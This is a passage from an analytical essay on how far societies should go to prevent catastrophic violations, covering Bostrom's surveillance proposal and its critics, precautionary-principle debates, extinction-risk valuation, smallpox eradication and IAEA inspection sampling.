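Suppose a million people have access to such a technology, and each has a one in a million chance of misusing it in a given year. The expected number of misuses is then one a year, and the chance of a decade without any is about one in 22,000. Bostrom writes that, because of the apocalyptic residual, deterrence would be inadequate "even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught".

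Reducing misuse to one case in 1,000 years would require the authorities to stop 99.9 percent of attempts, while the cost-benefit optimum of one case in 316 years would require them to stop 99.7 percent. People who reject the optimum on principle would therefore want almost the same police force as people who accept it.

Reducing access can prevent as much misuse as stopping attempts. If only 1,000 people could use the technology, there would be one misuse in 1,000 years even if the authorities never stopped anybody. For biology, Bostrom favors limits on access such as background checks on laboratory staff and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. These limits stop working once the ingredients are available everywhere. If all 8 billion people had access and the same yearly chance of misuse, there would be 8,000 attempts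 a year, and the authorities would have to stop all but one in 8 million to keep misuse to once in 1,000 years.

### Watching everyone

For that situation, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a device worn around the neck with cameras and microphones that record continuously. Software classifies what the wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide people's names and faces until investigators need them.

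Bostrom calculates that watching everyone in the world would take less than 1 percent of world output if the cost fell to around $140 per person a year. For 8 billion people, that is about $1.1 trillion a year. He doesn't claim that anyone could build the system for that today, but he thinks that at that price it might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

A cost-benefit analyst could agree with him, depending largely on the size of the apocalyptic residual. If there were one attempted misuse a year, and each would do $10 trillion of harm if it succeeded, a system that stopped 99.9 percent of attempts would avert $9.99 trillion of expected harm a year for $1.1 trillion. With fewer than about one attempt every nine years, the system would cost more than it saved, even if privacy were worth nothing.

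Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the world isn't vulnerable, not that it is. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of surveillance, because he thinks they are well known, and he doesn't reach an overall judgment on whether to build such a system. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as tracking dangerous materials and monitoring scientists in laboratories. His argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority condemns.

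Bostrom also worries that a surveillance system would take years to build, while a blogger might explain within days how to turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon. One option is to build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off. He admits that such "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to switch the system on fully.

### What the critics say

The most obvious objection is that somebody would abuse the surveillance system. Bostrom quotes the writer Sanchez, who warned in 2013 that a system of cameras in people's homes might operate lawfully for years, but would be hard to dismantle and would give too much power to anyone who later chose to misuse it. Bostrom also concedes that surveillance could protect dictators from rebellion. If the wrong people captured a world government, they might never allow the experiments that could show people a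 better way to live. That harm would be irreversible too, so the precautionary argument can be used both for and against such systems, much as Sunstein says about climate change and nuclear power.

Bostrom answers that the designers could require several independent parties to consent before the system operated, and could release only the information an investigation needed. He adds that a careful project started in calm times might forestall a worse one that a frightened government would rush through after an attack. Both are reasonable hopes, but he gives no example of a country that has managed either, and he leaves open how likely the safeguards are to work.

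Whether the danger of abuse outweighs the protection again depends on how many attempts there are. Suppose a lasting tyranny would be as bad as the catastrophe, and the surveillance system had a one in 1,000 chance of producing one each year. If the system prevented nearly one catastrophe a year, it would be well worth that risk. But if each of the million people had only a one in a billion chance of misusing the technology, one misuse would occur in 1,000 years without surveillance, and the system would replace the risk of catastrophe with an equal risk of tyranny.

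In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that the apocalyptic residual isn't a fixed number of people, because totalitarianism creates many of its members. His example comes from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which Red Guards beat an astrophysicist's father to death and she later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Growing surveillance could set off a vicious circle in which oppression produces more attackers, who then justify more oppression.

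A novel isn't evidence of how often this happens, but we can calculate when it would matter. If surveillance stopped 99.9 percent of attempts, it would do more harm than good only if it multiplied the number of attempts by more than 1,000. If it stopped only half of them, more than doubling the number would be enough. The objection is therefore much more serious for the partial surveillance that governments could introduce soon than for the nearly perfect system Bostrom imagines.

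Ćirković would prefer to map possible technologies in advance, so that researchers can avoid the dangerous ones, and to deradicalize potential attackers. Bostrom expects little from deradicalization. He guesses that halving the number of potential attackers would cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. Suppose 1,000 people would attack, and the number needed is equally likely to be below ten, in the tens, in the hundreds or in the thousands. Cutting the attackers to 500 reduces the chance of devastation only from 75 percent to about 67 percent. If one attack is enough and there is one a year, halving the rate still leaves a better than 99 percent chance of an attack within a decade. Deradicalization helps more when attacks are already rare, since halving a rate of one in 1,000 years adds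 1,000 years to the average wait.

Nobody knows how large the residual is. Bostrom calls it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to it, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide, but he gives no data. As evidence that such people exist, he points to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons and which he thinks would probably have used them. Willing people may still fail to carry out an attack. If it takes five people working for a year, they have to find and trust one another, and the police have many more chances to notice. Ćirković suspects that even the easier attacks would need a minimum number of people working together.

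A technology that makes the end of civilization nearly inevitable may not exist. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, sets out a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that we are extremely unlikely to develop one, even without new kinds of policing. He treats the two hypotheses as opposite ends of a range. He suggests that past survival is weak evidence for the friendly end, because billions of years of random natural processes have covered only a tiny fraction of the possible ways to destroy the world, whereas someone who understands the chemistry can look for the dangerous ones directly.

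He also notes that a world's vulnerability depends partly on circumstances that can change. Whether a pathogen causes a pandemic, for example, depends on how well people's immune systems can respond. A vaccine or better ventilation could therefore make the world less vulnerable without surveillance. In the running example, these measures lower q, the chance that a violation causes the catastrophe, and they work equally well against attackers who are not deterred by threats.

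### Exactly zero, or only very low

Neither argument shows that the best violation rate is exactly zero. Bostrom asks for the power to stop forbidden acts "with extremely high reliability", which is short of certainty. His argument shows that punishment alone can't make the rate low enough, and that getting it that low may be worth an enormous amount of money. But if a system stops 99.9 percent of attempts, someone still has to decide whether to pay for 99.99 percent.

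The argument from repeated risks also does not require a rate of zero. It rules out running the same risk forever, but a rate that starts at one in 316 years and falls steadily would satisfy it. A society with a strong aversion to ruin might want the rate to start much lower and fall much faster, but that rate would still be above zero.

Only the claim that ruin is infinitely bad implies that the optimal level of violations is zero, but it also implies that all nonzero levels are equally bad. One violation in 316 years and one in a million years would have the same infinite expected harm, so a government that couldn't reach zero would have no reason to prefer the second. In practice, Taleb and colleagues apply the claim less literally. They say that some risks are practically zero, and that when an event's possible sizes vary only mildly, a rise in the chance of ruin from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰ is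 not much of a worry. That is sensible, but it means that they too accept some positive probability of ruin.

Their argument is more convincing as advice about what to permit. A government can refuse every license for a ruinous activity, grant no exemptions, and stop every attempt it hears about. It then permits no violations, even though it can't guarantee that none will happen. In theory, a government could make exceptions and still limit the total risk. If it were willing to accept a 1 percent chance of ruin over all time, it could approve about 100 gambles that each carried a one in 10,000 chance of ruin, and then no more. But the 101st application would offer the same benefits as the earlier ones at the same small risk, so officials would probably approve it too.

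## Whether the loss can be weighed against other goods

The calculation behind a nonzero optimum works only if the catastrophe loss, H, is finite and people may trade it off against other goods. Disagreement about the optimal rate may therefore come from a more basic disagreement about whether a catastrophe belongs on the same scale as money and ordinary risks to life.

### An expected loss without limit

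The economist Martin Weitzman argued in a 2009 paper on climate change that the expected loss from a catastrophe can be infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem. In his argument, any outcome that leaves people something to consume is a finite loss, yet the average over all the outcomes can still be infinite. Taleb and colleagues instead reach an infinite loss by counting extinction as infinitely harmful.

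The argument starts from how much utility people lose as they get poorer. Martin and Pindyck use η to measure how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 2, utility is −1/C, where C is consumption as a share of today's. Utility is then −1 today, −10 if consumption falls to a tenth, and −1,000 if it falls to a thousandth, with no lower limit as consumption approaches zero.

Weitzman then considered how people estimate the odds of a collapse. If outcomes followed a bell curve and people knew its spread, extreme collapses would be too improbable to affect the average much. But people have to estimate the spread from a limited record, and the true spread may be larger. Allowing for this gives the distribution a "fat tail", meaning that the probability falls slowly as outcomes get worse.

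The table compares a fat tail with a thinner one. Each further tenfold fall in consumption is a tenth as likely as the one before in the fat tail, and a hundredth as likely in the thinner one.

| Consumption falls to | Loss of utility | Chance (fat tail) | Expected loss | Chance (thinner tail) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 9 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.009 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.009 |
| A hundredth | 99 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0099 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00099 |
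| A thousandth | 999 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00999 | 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 |

The expected losses add up to about 0.01 with the thinner tail, however far the table continues, but with the fat tail every further row adds another 0.01, so the total has no limit. Weitzman uses an even fatter tail. His theorem shows that the amount people would give up now for one more unit of certain consumption in the future also grows without limit, for the same reason.

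William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem holds only under restrictive conditions. The tail must be very fat, society must be unable to learn about the danger and act in time, and people must be so averse to risk that their utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero.

Removing any of these conditions can make the expected loss finite. For example, if utility can't fall below −1,000, the expected loss from the fat tail is about 0.03. Nordhaus's point about learning applies well to climate change, since a society can measure warming for decades and cut emissions if the warming proves severe. The point is much weaker when a single undetected violation might release a pathogen.

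Weitzman put a floor under consumption, tied to what people would pay to avoid the end of civilization. This makes the result finite, and he didn't conclude that society should spend everything it has on prevention. But the answer depends heavily on the floor, and nobody has data that would show where it should be. With the odds in the fat-tailed column, lowering the floor to a tenth of its level makes an extra unit of certain future consumption about ten times as valuable.

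The philosopher Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, notes that Weitzman assumes there is no limit to how bad a catastrophe can be. He cites the philosopher John Broome's reply: "We are a finite species living on a finite planet". This seems right, and it means an optimal violation rate exists. But a society that knows H only to within a factor of 100 can estimate that rate only to within a factor of ten.

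### Prices and sanctions

Other people refuse, on moral or legal grounds, to weigh the loss at all, whatever its size. The legal scholar Robert Cooter distinguishes prices from sanctions in *Prices and Sanctions* (1984). A price is what someone pays to do a thing the law allows, such as parking at a meter. A sanction is a penalty for doing a thing the law forbids, such as blocking a fire station. Even if both drivers pay $50, only the one who blocked the fire station has done something wrong.

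A fine equal to the expected harm works as a price, because anyone who gains more than the fine can pay it and go ahead. Cooter argued that the choice between prices and sanctions should depend on what officials know. If they can measure the harm an act does to others but can't tell how much of the activity is best, they should set a price and let people decide. If they know what conduct they want but can't measure the harm, they should forbid everything else and set the penalty well above what anyone would gain by disobeying.

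Officials dealing with catastrophic risks are usually in the second position. Suppose a firm would gain $500 million from a violation that might cause a $10 trillion loss. The right price for the violation is $10 billion if the probability of catastrophe, q, is one in 1,000, and $100 million if q is one in 100,000. If q is one in 1,000 but the regulator believes it is one in 100,000, the regulator will charge $100 million, and the firm will go ahead with a violation whose expected loss is $10 billion. A ban with an expected penalty above $500 million would stop the firm at either value of q.

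This is a good reason never to sell permission for such an act, but it doesn't determine how much a government should spend on enforcing the ban. Governments limit what they spend on detectives, for example, even though they don't sell permits for murder.

### Rights and risk

Rights-based writers object to the trade itself, because adding up gains and losses allows one person's benefit to offset a danger to someone else who may never have agreed to it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked why a society shouldn't let people violate one another's rights as long as they pay full compensation afterwards. Part of his answer was that people would fear some of these acts even if they knew they would be compensated. When the harm is ruin, there may be no one left to compensate, and nobody could get the consent of 8 billion people in advance.

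The objection is persuasive when someone knowingly brings about a catastrophe. It is harder to apply to small probabilities, as Nozick recognized. If people have a right that nobody impose any chance of death on them, then nobody may drive a car or fly a plane over a house. If they have a right only against large chances, someone has to say how large, which is hard to do without considering what people gain from cars and planes.

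In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) defends a similar refusal to trade but doesn't appeal to rights. He argues that we call some outcomes catastrophic because they differ in kind from the rest, so even large benefits can't make up for them.

### The conflict with other principles of choice

A government that refuses to trade the loss against other goods, or trades only a little, may have to give up other principles that most people accept. *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (Peterson 2006) proves that nobody can follow a certain cautious rule and also meet three requirements. The rule is to prefer the option that is less likely to end in catastrophe if the difference is large enough and the chances aren't negligible. The requirements are that preferences form a consistent ranking, that nobody prefer an option that is never better and sometimes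 worse, and that changes in the chances of ordinary outcomes can exactly offset some change in the chance of a catastrophe.

Daniel Steel, one of the critics of the last requirement, objected that people with only rough, qualitative information can't say what would exactly offset what. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) therefore replaced it with the weaker requirement that a good enough chance of ordinary benefits can at least make up for some non-negligible increase in the chance of a catastrophe. He thinks people already accept this. Most support research on artificial intelligence, for instance, despite warnings of catastrophe, because they expect benefits such as fewer traffic deaths.

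A cautious regulator could allow such trades by ignoring small differences in risk. Suppose it ignores any difference below one in a million. A manufacturer offers ten successive improvements to a pesticide, each of which raises crop yields and adds one in 5 million to the chance of a catastrophe. The regulator prefers every version to the one before it. But the last version's chance of causing a catastrophe is two in a million higher than the original's, so the regulator also prefers the original to the last, which makes its preferences circular.

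Alternatively, the regulator could accept any risk below a fixed threshold. If the threshold is one in a million, ten chemicals that each carry a risk of one in 5 million all pass. But together they carry a risk of about two in a million, which is above the threshold, even if they don't interact. Stefánsson points out that the regulator therefore can't safely judge each chemical when a farmer applies to use it. It would have to consider every chemical that anyone will ever propose at the same time, which is impossible. It could keep a running total of the risk instead, but then a useful chemical might fail only because ten less useful ones came first.

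These results don't apply to people who reject all trades between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Stefánsson calls their view "too implausible to deserve serious discussion", but doesn't show that it is inconsistent. Paul Bartha, C. Tyler DesRoches and Steel have since worked out a version that avoids the circles. Their rule is to choose the option with the lowest chance of catastrophe, and to consider ordinary gains and losses only when that chance is equal.

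Stefánsson, in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, answers this version with the example of the Large Hadron Collider. Before the physics laboratory CERN tested it in 2008, a few critics, including the biochemist Otto Rössler, warned that it might create a black hole that would end humanity. CERN's safety review found no danger, because nature had already produced similar collisions many times. The critics were almost certainly wrong, but nobody could be completely certain. Under the rule, CERN would have had to cancel the experiment, however tiny the chance of disaster and however valuable the results.

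The rule also needs a line between catastrophes and lesser losses. Stefánsson imagines a government deciding whether to lock down during an epidemic. Suppose it counts 10,000 patients in intensive care as a catastrophe. If its experts predict at most 9,999 patients without a lockdown, a large enough economic gain can justify staying open. If an unreliable expert then predicts 10,000 and has some small chance of being right, no economic gain can justify it. One patient shouldn't make that much difference. Blurring the line doesn't solve the problem, because then either the government's choices can again form a cycle or it sometimes has no permissible choice. Counting the loss as infinite from 10,000 patients upwards causes the same problem.

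A rule that puts avoiding catastrophe before everything else would override fairness as well as money, as an example in Stefánsson's survey shows. Ann and Bob are the only doctors in a remote village that would struggle to attract new ones. Either Ann dies for certain, or Ann and Bob each face an independent 50 percent chance of death. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but sharing the risk is fairer to Ann. The rule would still sacrifice her, because sharing the risk brings a 25 percent chance that the village loses both doctors.

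Stefánsson concedes that the strict rule may do well in practice when nobody can estimate the probabilities, because attempts to calculate the best choice may do worse. That makes the rule a reasonable shortcut, which a government could drop if it had better estimates.

### When both choices risk a catastrophe

Suppose a ban would cut the yearly chance of one catastrophe by one in a million but raise the chance of another by two in a million. Such trade-offs do occur. Stefánsson discusses solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet artificially and make a climate catastrophe less likely, but might cause an unforeseen disaster. *High risk, low reward*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, mentions asteroid deflection systems, which could prevent a natural impact but which someone could also use to send an asteroid towards the Earth. Some of the writers most worried about human extinction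 think such misuse is the greater danger.

If each catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the ban averts $10 million of expected harm a year but causes $20 million, so the government should reject it. It should also reject the ban under the strict rule that Bartha and his colleagues defend, at least in the version that minimizes the expected number of equally bad catastrophes. A person who refuses to accept a risk of catastrophe in exchange for money can therefore still accept a risk of one catastrophe to avoid a greater risk of another.

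Other ways of refusing to weigh the loss do worse when either option could cause a catastrophic loss. If both losses are treated as infinite, comparing them gives no reason to choose either option. A strong precautionary principle forbids both options, so it leads "in no direction at all" (Sunstein, 2003, *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*).

A rights-based rule might distinguish between imposing a risk and failing to prevent one. The government would then reject the ban, because the ban would impose a new risk of ruin. But the rule would still forbid the ban if the numbers were reversed, so that the ban removed a two-in-a-million chance of ruin and added a one-in-a-million chance. A rule meant to protect people's right not to be ruined would then leave everyone more likely to be ruined. A rule based only on the total chance of ruin would avoid this result, but it would trade one risk for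 another.

The two catastrophes may also differ in size. Suppose the first would kill all 8 billion people and the second 5 billion. In expectation, the ban prevents 8,000 deaths a year and causes 10,000. Someone who gives extinction absolute priority has to support the ban, even if it raised the chance of the second catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which would add 500 million expected deaths. To avoid this, they have to say how many times worse extinction is than the deaths of 5 billion people, and any finite answer puts the two on one scale. The same reasoning applies to a catastrophe that kills 4 billion, then 3 billion, and so on down to a train crash. It is hard to find a point in this series where comparison should stop, and governments already weigh the risk of train crashes against money.

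Precaution can still have a smaller role. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, extends Peterson's results to cases in which people can't compare all the probabilities or all the values involved. He suggests that the conflict may arise from applying trade-offs and caution at the same time, and considers applying them one after the other. In one version, a regulator first keeps every option that comes out best on at least one reasonable estimate of the probabilities, then uses a cautious rule to choose among them.

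Suppose an activity would yield $1 billion but might cause a $10 trillion loss. If reasonable estimates of the chance of that loss range from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, the expected loss is between $100 million and $10 billion. Permitting the activity is best on only some of these estimates, so the regulator takes the cautious option and forbids it. If the highest reasonable estimate were one in 100,000, the expected loss would be at most $100 million, and the regulator would permit the activity. This rule would have let CERN go ahead if the value of the experiment exceeded the expected loss on every reasonable estimate. The rule strongly favors precaution when experts disagree, but it works only if the loss, H, is finite.

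### How other dangers change the loss

If the catastrophe is extinction, even a finite H isn't fixed, because the loss depends on how long humanity would otherwise have survived. Thorstad uses this to argue that a high risk of extinction can be a reason to spend less on reducing it, though people who think extinction is likely usually take the danger as a reason to spend more.

In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value, v, and humanity faces the same chance of extinction, r, in each. Preventing an extinction in this century is then worth v/r. That is five centuries of human life if r is 20 percent and 500 centuries if r is 0.2 percent. Lowering this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points is therefore worth half a year of human life at the higher risk and 50 years at the lower one. Preventing an extinction is worth less when r is high because another threat is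 likely to wipe out humanity soon afterwards.

Reducing the risk by a given fraction is worth the same whether the risk is 20 percent or 2 percent. Halving the 20 percent risk removes ten times as much danger, but the future it protects has a tenth of the value.

We can add Thorstad's point to the running example. Suppose every violation would end a society that produces $30 trillion a year, and other dangers would end it with probability b in any given year. The society then lasts 1/(n + b) years on average, where n is the violation rate. After paying for prevention, it has $30 trillion − K/n a year to live on. The best violation rate maximizes the product of the two:

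($30 trillion − K/n) / (n + b)

| Risk per century from other dangers | Optimal violation rate | Prevention cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | One in 150,000 years | $15 trillion |
| 0.2 percent | One in 82,000 years | $8.2 trillion |
| 20 percent | One in 11,000 years | $1.1 trillion |

Other dangers make a large difference to the answer, as Thorstad's argument implies. But all three rates are far below the one violation in 316 years that was optimal when a violation cost $10 trillion, and the first would take half of everything the society produces. Finite stakes can therefore justify extremely strict prevention. (These figures give a distant year the same weight as this one and count only output. A society that discounted the future would spend less.)

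The conclusion also changes if a society can reduce risks permanently. At a risk of 20 percent a century, Thorstad calculates that cutting the risk by 10 percent in every future century is worth five-ninths of a century of human life. Cutting it by 90 percent is worth 45 centuries, and by the same formula a 99 percent cut is worth 495. The last reductions are worth the most because each one protects a longer future. Removing one permanent threat of extinction can therefore make it more worthwhile to remove another, whereas in Martin and Pindyck's example of the plague and the flood, removing one threat made it less worthwhile to remove the other.

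Reducing today's risk is worth more if the danger will soon pass. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces that chance every day for a year. The first should do almost anything to survive until Monday, because a long life may follow. The second will almost certainly die whatever he does, and might as well enjoy the time he has. If humanity faces a 20 percent risk in each of the next two centuries and 0.1 percent a century after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries of human life. The same cut is worth 2.8 centuries if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, and only 0.1 if it lasts 50.

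Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly, because people who think extinction is likely usually blame powerful new technology, and later technology will be more powerful still. He also criticizes Trammell and Aschenbrenner for treating consumption as the source of the danger in an earlier version of their argument that growing wealth will eventually make humanity safer. Their later model, in which technology raises the danger, answers part of this criticism. How strictly a government should prevent one kind of extinction therefore depends partly on whether it expects anyone to deal with the others.

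## Whether zero can be reached, and what the last reductions cost

People who agree about the size of the loss, H, can still disagree about the best violation rate, because that rate also depends on what the last reductions cost. The running example rules out zero by assuming that prevention costs K/n, but real costs may not follow that formula.

The table keeps the harm per violation at $10 trillion and changes only the cost of prevention.

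| How prevention cost behaves near zero | Cheapest violation rate | Harm plus prevention cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles with each halving of the rate (K/n) | One in 316 years | $63.2 billion |
| Rises by $1 billion with each halving, starting from 100 violations a year | One in 6,900 years | $20.8 billion |
| Follows K/n at first, then levels off at $10 billion | Zero | $10 billion |
| Follows K/n, but banning the whole activity costs $50 billion | Zero | $50 billion |

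If another halving always costs the same $1 billion, zero still cannot be reached, but the best rate is about 22 times lower than under K/n. If the cost levels off, zero can be the cheapest rate. That row uses K/(n + 0.01), which is almost the same as K/n when violations are common but never exceeds $10 billion. Going from one violation in 1,000 years to none costs an extra $909 million a year and avoids $10 billion of expected harm. Zero is then a corner optimum, the kind of result Becker restricted his cost assumptions to avoid.

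### Banning the whole activity

A government can stop everyone from carrying out a dangerous activity, instead of catching only those who do it badly. The cost of this is finite even where the cost of perfect policing is not.

With prevention cost K/n, the best nonzero policy costs 2√(Kh) a year in harm and prevention together, which is $63.2 billion here. A ban is better if it costs less than that, counting enforcement and whatever people lose by giving up the activity. If an industry produces $40 billion a year of irreplaceable benefits and enforcing a ban costs $5 billion a year, the ban costs $45 billion and is the better policy. If the benefits are $60 billion, the ban costs $65 billion, so it is better to keep the industry and accept one violation in 316 years.

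Few useful activities are dangerous enough to justify a ban under this test. If only one violation in 1,000 causes the catastrophe, the best nonzero policy costs $2 billion a year, so a $45 billion ban is far too expensive. If each violation does $10,000 of harm, a ban must cost less than $2 million to be worthwhile.

People also break bans, and a ban that drives the activity underground could easily leave one secret violation every 500 years. The expected harm would then be $20 billion a year, bringing the total for the $45 billion ban to $65 billion, slightly more than the total for policing the industry.

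Removing a danger permanently is worth more, because the policing can stop too. At a discount rate of 3 percent, paying $63.2 billion a year forever is equivalent to paying about $2.1 trillion now, so a government should be willing to pay up to that much once to end the danger for good. Health authorities did something like this with smallpox, at a tiny fraction of the price.

### Smallpox

Public health experts have long argued over whether to eradicate diseases or only control them. Edward Jenner, who pioneered vaccination, predicted "the annihilation of the Small Pox" in 1801, as Miller, Barrett and Henderson recount in *Control and Eradication*.

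Scott Barrett's *Eradication versus control* (2004) explains why eradicating a disease can be cheaper than controlling it. Suppose a disease dies out once the world vaccinates 80 percent of children, and each percentage point costs $1 million a year. If the world vaccinates 78 percent, it will pay $78 million a year for as long as the disease exists. Vaccinating 81 percent for ten years would cost an extra $30 million, and then everybody could stop. Barrett concludes that if eradication is feasible, holding a disease at a very low level indefinitely is never the best policy. In *Optimal Disease Eradication* (2007), Barrett and Hoel derive the same result from a model of how a disease spreads over time. They find that the best policy is either a low vaccination rate or eradication, and in special cases either no vaccination or eradication.

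The last few cases of a disease may be the most expensive to prevent, but preventing them ends all the costs of the disease. In 1967, smallpox still killed 1.5 to 2 million people a year in developing countries, although richer countries had eliminated it. The eradication program spent about $100 million of international money over roughly ten years, and Barrett puts the savings at $1.35 billion a year. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefits were about 450 times the cost.

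That ratio counts only what rich countries paid, which was about a third of the cost of eliminating smallpox from developing countries. Counting the whole cost would reduce the ratio to about 150. But the estimate of the benefits is also far too low. Even if the entire $1.35 billion represented deaths avoided, that would be no more than $900 per death. On any reasonable value of life, eradicating smallpox was an even better investment than Barrett's figure implies.

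The smallpox eradication program nearly failed. Its leaders later wrote that the margin between success and failure was narrow and that political luck often decided the outcome. The United States saved about $150 million a year by no longer vaccinating, so it would have gained even if it had paid the whole international cost itself. Yet money was short until Sweden and others contributed more. Barrett (2007) concludes in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that success was not inevitable, although economic theory suggested that eradication should have been easy to finance.

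Eradication is also hard because it has to succeed everywhere at once. If 190 countries each had an independent 99 percent chance of eliminating a disease, the chance that all would succeed would be about 15 percent. Many poor countries tried to eliminate smallpox on their own and failed. India stood to save about as much as the United States, at an extra cost of $17 million, but it lacked the technical and managerial skill. A country may also have nothing to gain from eliminating a disease even when the world would benefit, and then somebody has to pay or compel it. The World Health Organization can't punish countries that refuse, and Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, argues that eradication will generally require strong international institutions.

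Polio shows how long the last stage of eradication can take. When Barrett wrote in 2004, health officials expected to end polio by about 2005 and save the world $1.5 billion a year. Twenty years later, wild poliovirus was still circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Estimates of the cost of reaching zero can therefore be badly wrong even when a disease has gone from most of the world.

Barrett adds that a new disease may be worth eradicating quickly but not after it has become established, because an early campaign has to vaccinate fewer people. The same is probably true of eliminating a dangerous activity, since closing three laboratories is much cheaper than closing 3,000.

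Smallpox was an unusually good candidate for a target of zero because the virus can't come back by itself once nobody is infected. People can commit violations again as soon as the authorities stop looking, so a government that reaches zero violations usually has to keep paying to stay there. It can stop paying only if it removes the means of committing them, for example by destroying a material that nobody can make again.

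Even smallpox, which has been eradicated, could return. Two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially keep the virus. According to *The cost of disease eradication. Smallpox and bovine tuberculosis*, the end of routine vaccination has left much of the world's population highly susceptible to smallpox used as a weapon and to related viruses that people catch from animals. In the running example's terms, eradication made an outbreak much less likely but increased H, the loss if one happens.

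This doesn't make eradication a mistake. Smallpox was causing 1.5 million deaths a year in 1967, and a release that killed 100 million people would have to happen more than once every 67 years to exceed that rate. Better control would have prevented some of those deaths even without eradication. But the risk from a disease can remain after cases reach zero, and destroying the two official stocks of the virus would not rule out a secret one.

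### Finding the last violation

Secret stocks are hard to find partly because they are rare. Suppose inspectors choose at random among 1,000 sites, which might be laboratories, chemical plants or data centers covered by an agreement on AI. If only one site is violating, they have to inspect 900 different sites for a 90 percent chance of finding it. If 100 sites are violating, inspectors can miss most of them and still find one.

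The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, uses a formula for this when it checks stores of nuclear material:

inspections = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of sites or containers, D is the number with something wrong, and β is the acceptable chance of missing all of them. For 1,000 sites and a β of 10 percent, the formula gives these results.

| Violating sites | Inspections for a 90 percent chance of finding at least one |
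|---|---|
| 100 | 23 |
| 10 | 206 |
| 2 | 684 |
| 1 | 900 |

The formula is an approximation. By exact calculation, 22 inspections are enough for a 90 percent chance of finding a violator when 100 sites are violating. At $10,000 an inspection, that costs $220,000. The same chance costs $9 million if only one site is violating.

That rise is steep, but it has a limit. Another 100 inspections, for $1 million more, would cover every site and make the discovery certain. When the list of sites is complete, reaching zero therefore has a finite cost, in this case $10 million.

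Finding the violation takes even more work if inspectors make mistakes or the list is incomplete. If an inspector at the violating site notices the violation only 80 percent of the time, inspecting all 1,000 sites gives only an 80 percent chance of finding it. Reaching 90 percent would take about 1,625 inspections, with a second visit to 625 of the sites. And if there is a 5 percent chance that the violation is at an unlisted site, no number of visits to the listed sites can raise the chance of finding it above 95 percent. To do better, the authorities would have to search everywhere else, which leads towards the surveillance of whole populations that Bostrom describes.

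Good information lowers the cost of inspection. If a whistleblower narrows the search to ten sites, nine inspections give the same 90 percent chance of finding a violation as 900 random ones.

### Searching for missing nuclear material

For decades, the IAEA has checked that countries haven't diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons, which would be a rare but potentially catastrophic violation. It plans its searches around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. It also estimates how long a country would need to turn each kind of material into metal parts for a weapon. The table compares these estimates with the detection goals in the IAEA's 2001 glossary.

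| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | One year |

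For the most dangerous materials, the IAEA's one-month detection goal is longer than the conversion time. A country that took plutonium metal just after an inspection could have the weapon parts ready weeks before the IAEA was due to notice. But the conversion times assume that the country has already built and tested everything it needs, and they leave out the time to transport the material and assemble the weapon. The IAEA accepts slower detection in countries where it has concluded that nobody is hiding nuclear material or activities. Meeting the one-month goal might therefore still leave time to respond, but it doesn't guarantee that.

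The IAEA doesn't aim for certainty either. Its 2022 glossary lists three common levels for the chance that a check will find a diversion: 20, 50 and 90 percent. If a store has 200 containers, each with 2 kg of plutonium, someone would have to empty four to take a significant quantity (8 kg). By the IAEA's formula, inspectors would check 11 containers for a 20 percent chance of finding the diversion, 32 for a 50 percent chance and 88 for a 90 percent chance. To be certain of finding an empty container, they would have to check 197.

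A careful thief could instead take 100 grams from each of 80 containers. Inspectors would then need to check only six containers for a 90 percent chance of picking one with material missing. But they would need precise measurements, because counting or briefly scanning the containers wouldn't reveal such a small loss. The IAEA therefore divides its checks between quick methods that find large losses and slower ones that find small losses.

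Repeated checks can make up for a low chance of detection each time. If each monthly check had an independent 20 percent chance of finding a diversion, the chance of finding it within a year would be 93 percent. A year might be soon enough for low-enriched uranium but would be much too late for plutonium metal.

All these figures depend on inspectors having access. After military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA lost access to some of the sites and to the country's enriched uranium. In November, its director general told the agency's board that the status of that uranium "needs urgently to be addressed" (IAEA, 2025). The United States complained in its *U.S. Statement* to the board that Iran had not sent the required reports on its stockpiles for more than five months. The goal is to detect within one month any diversion of highly enriched uranium that has not yet been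 in a reactor.

### False alarms

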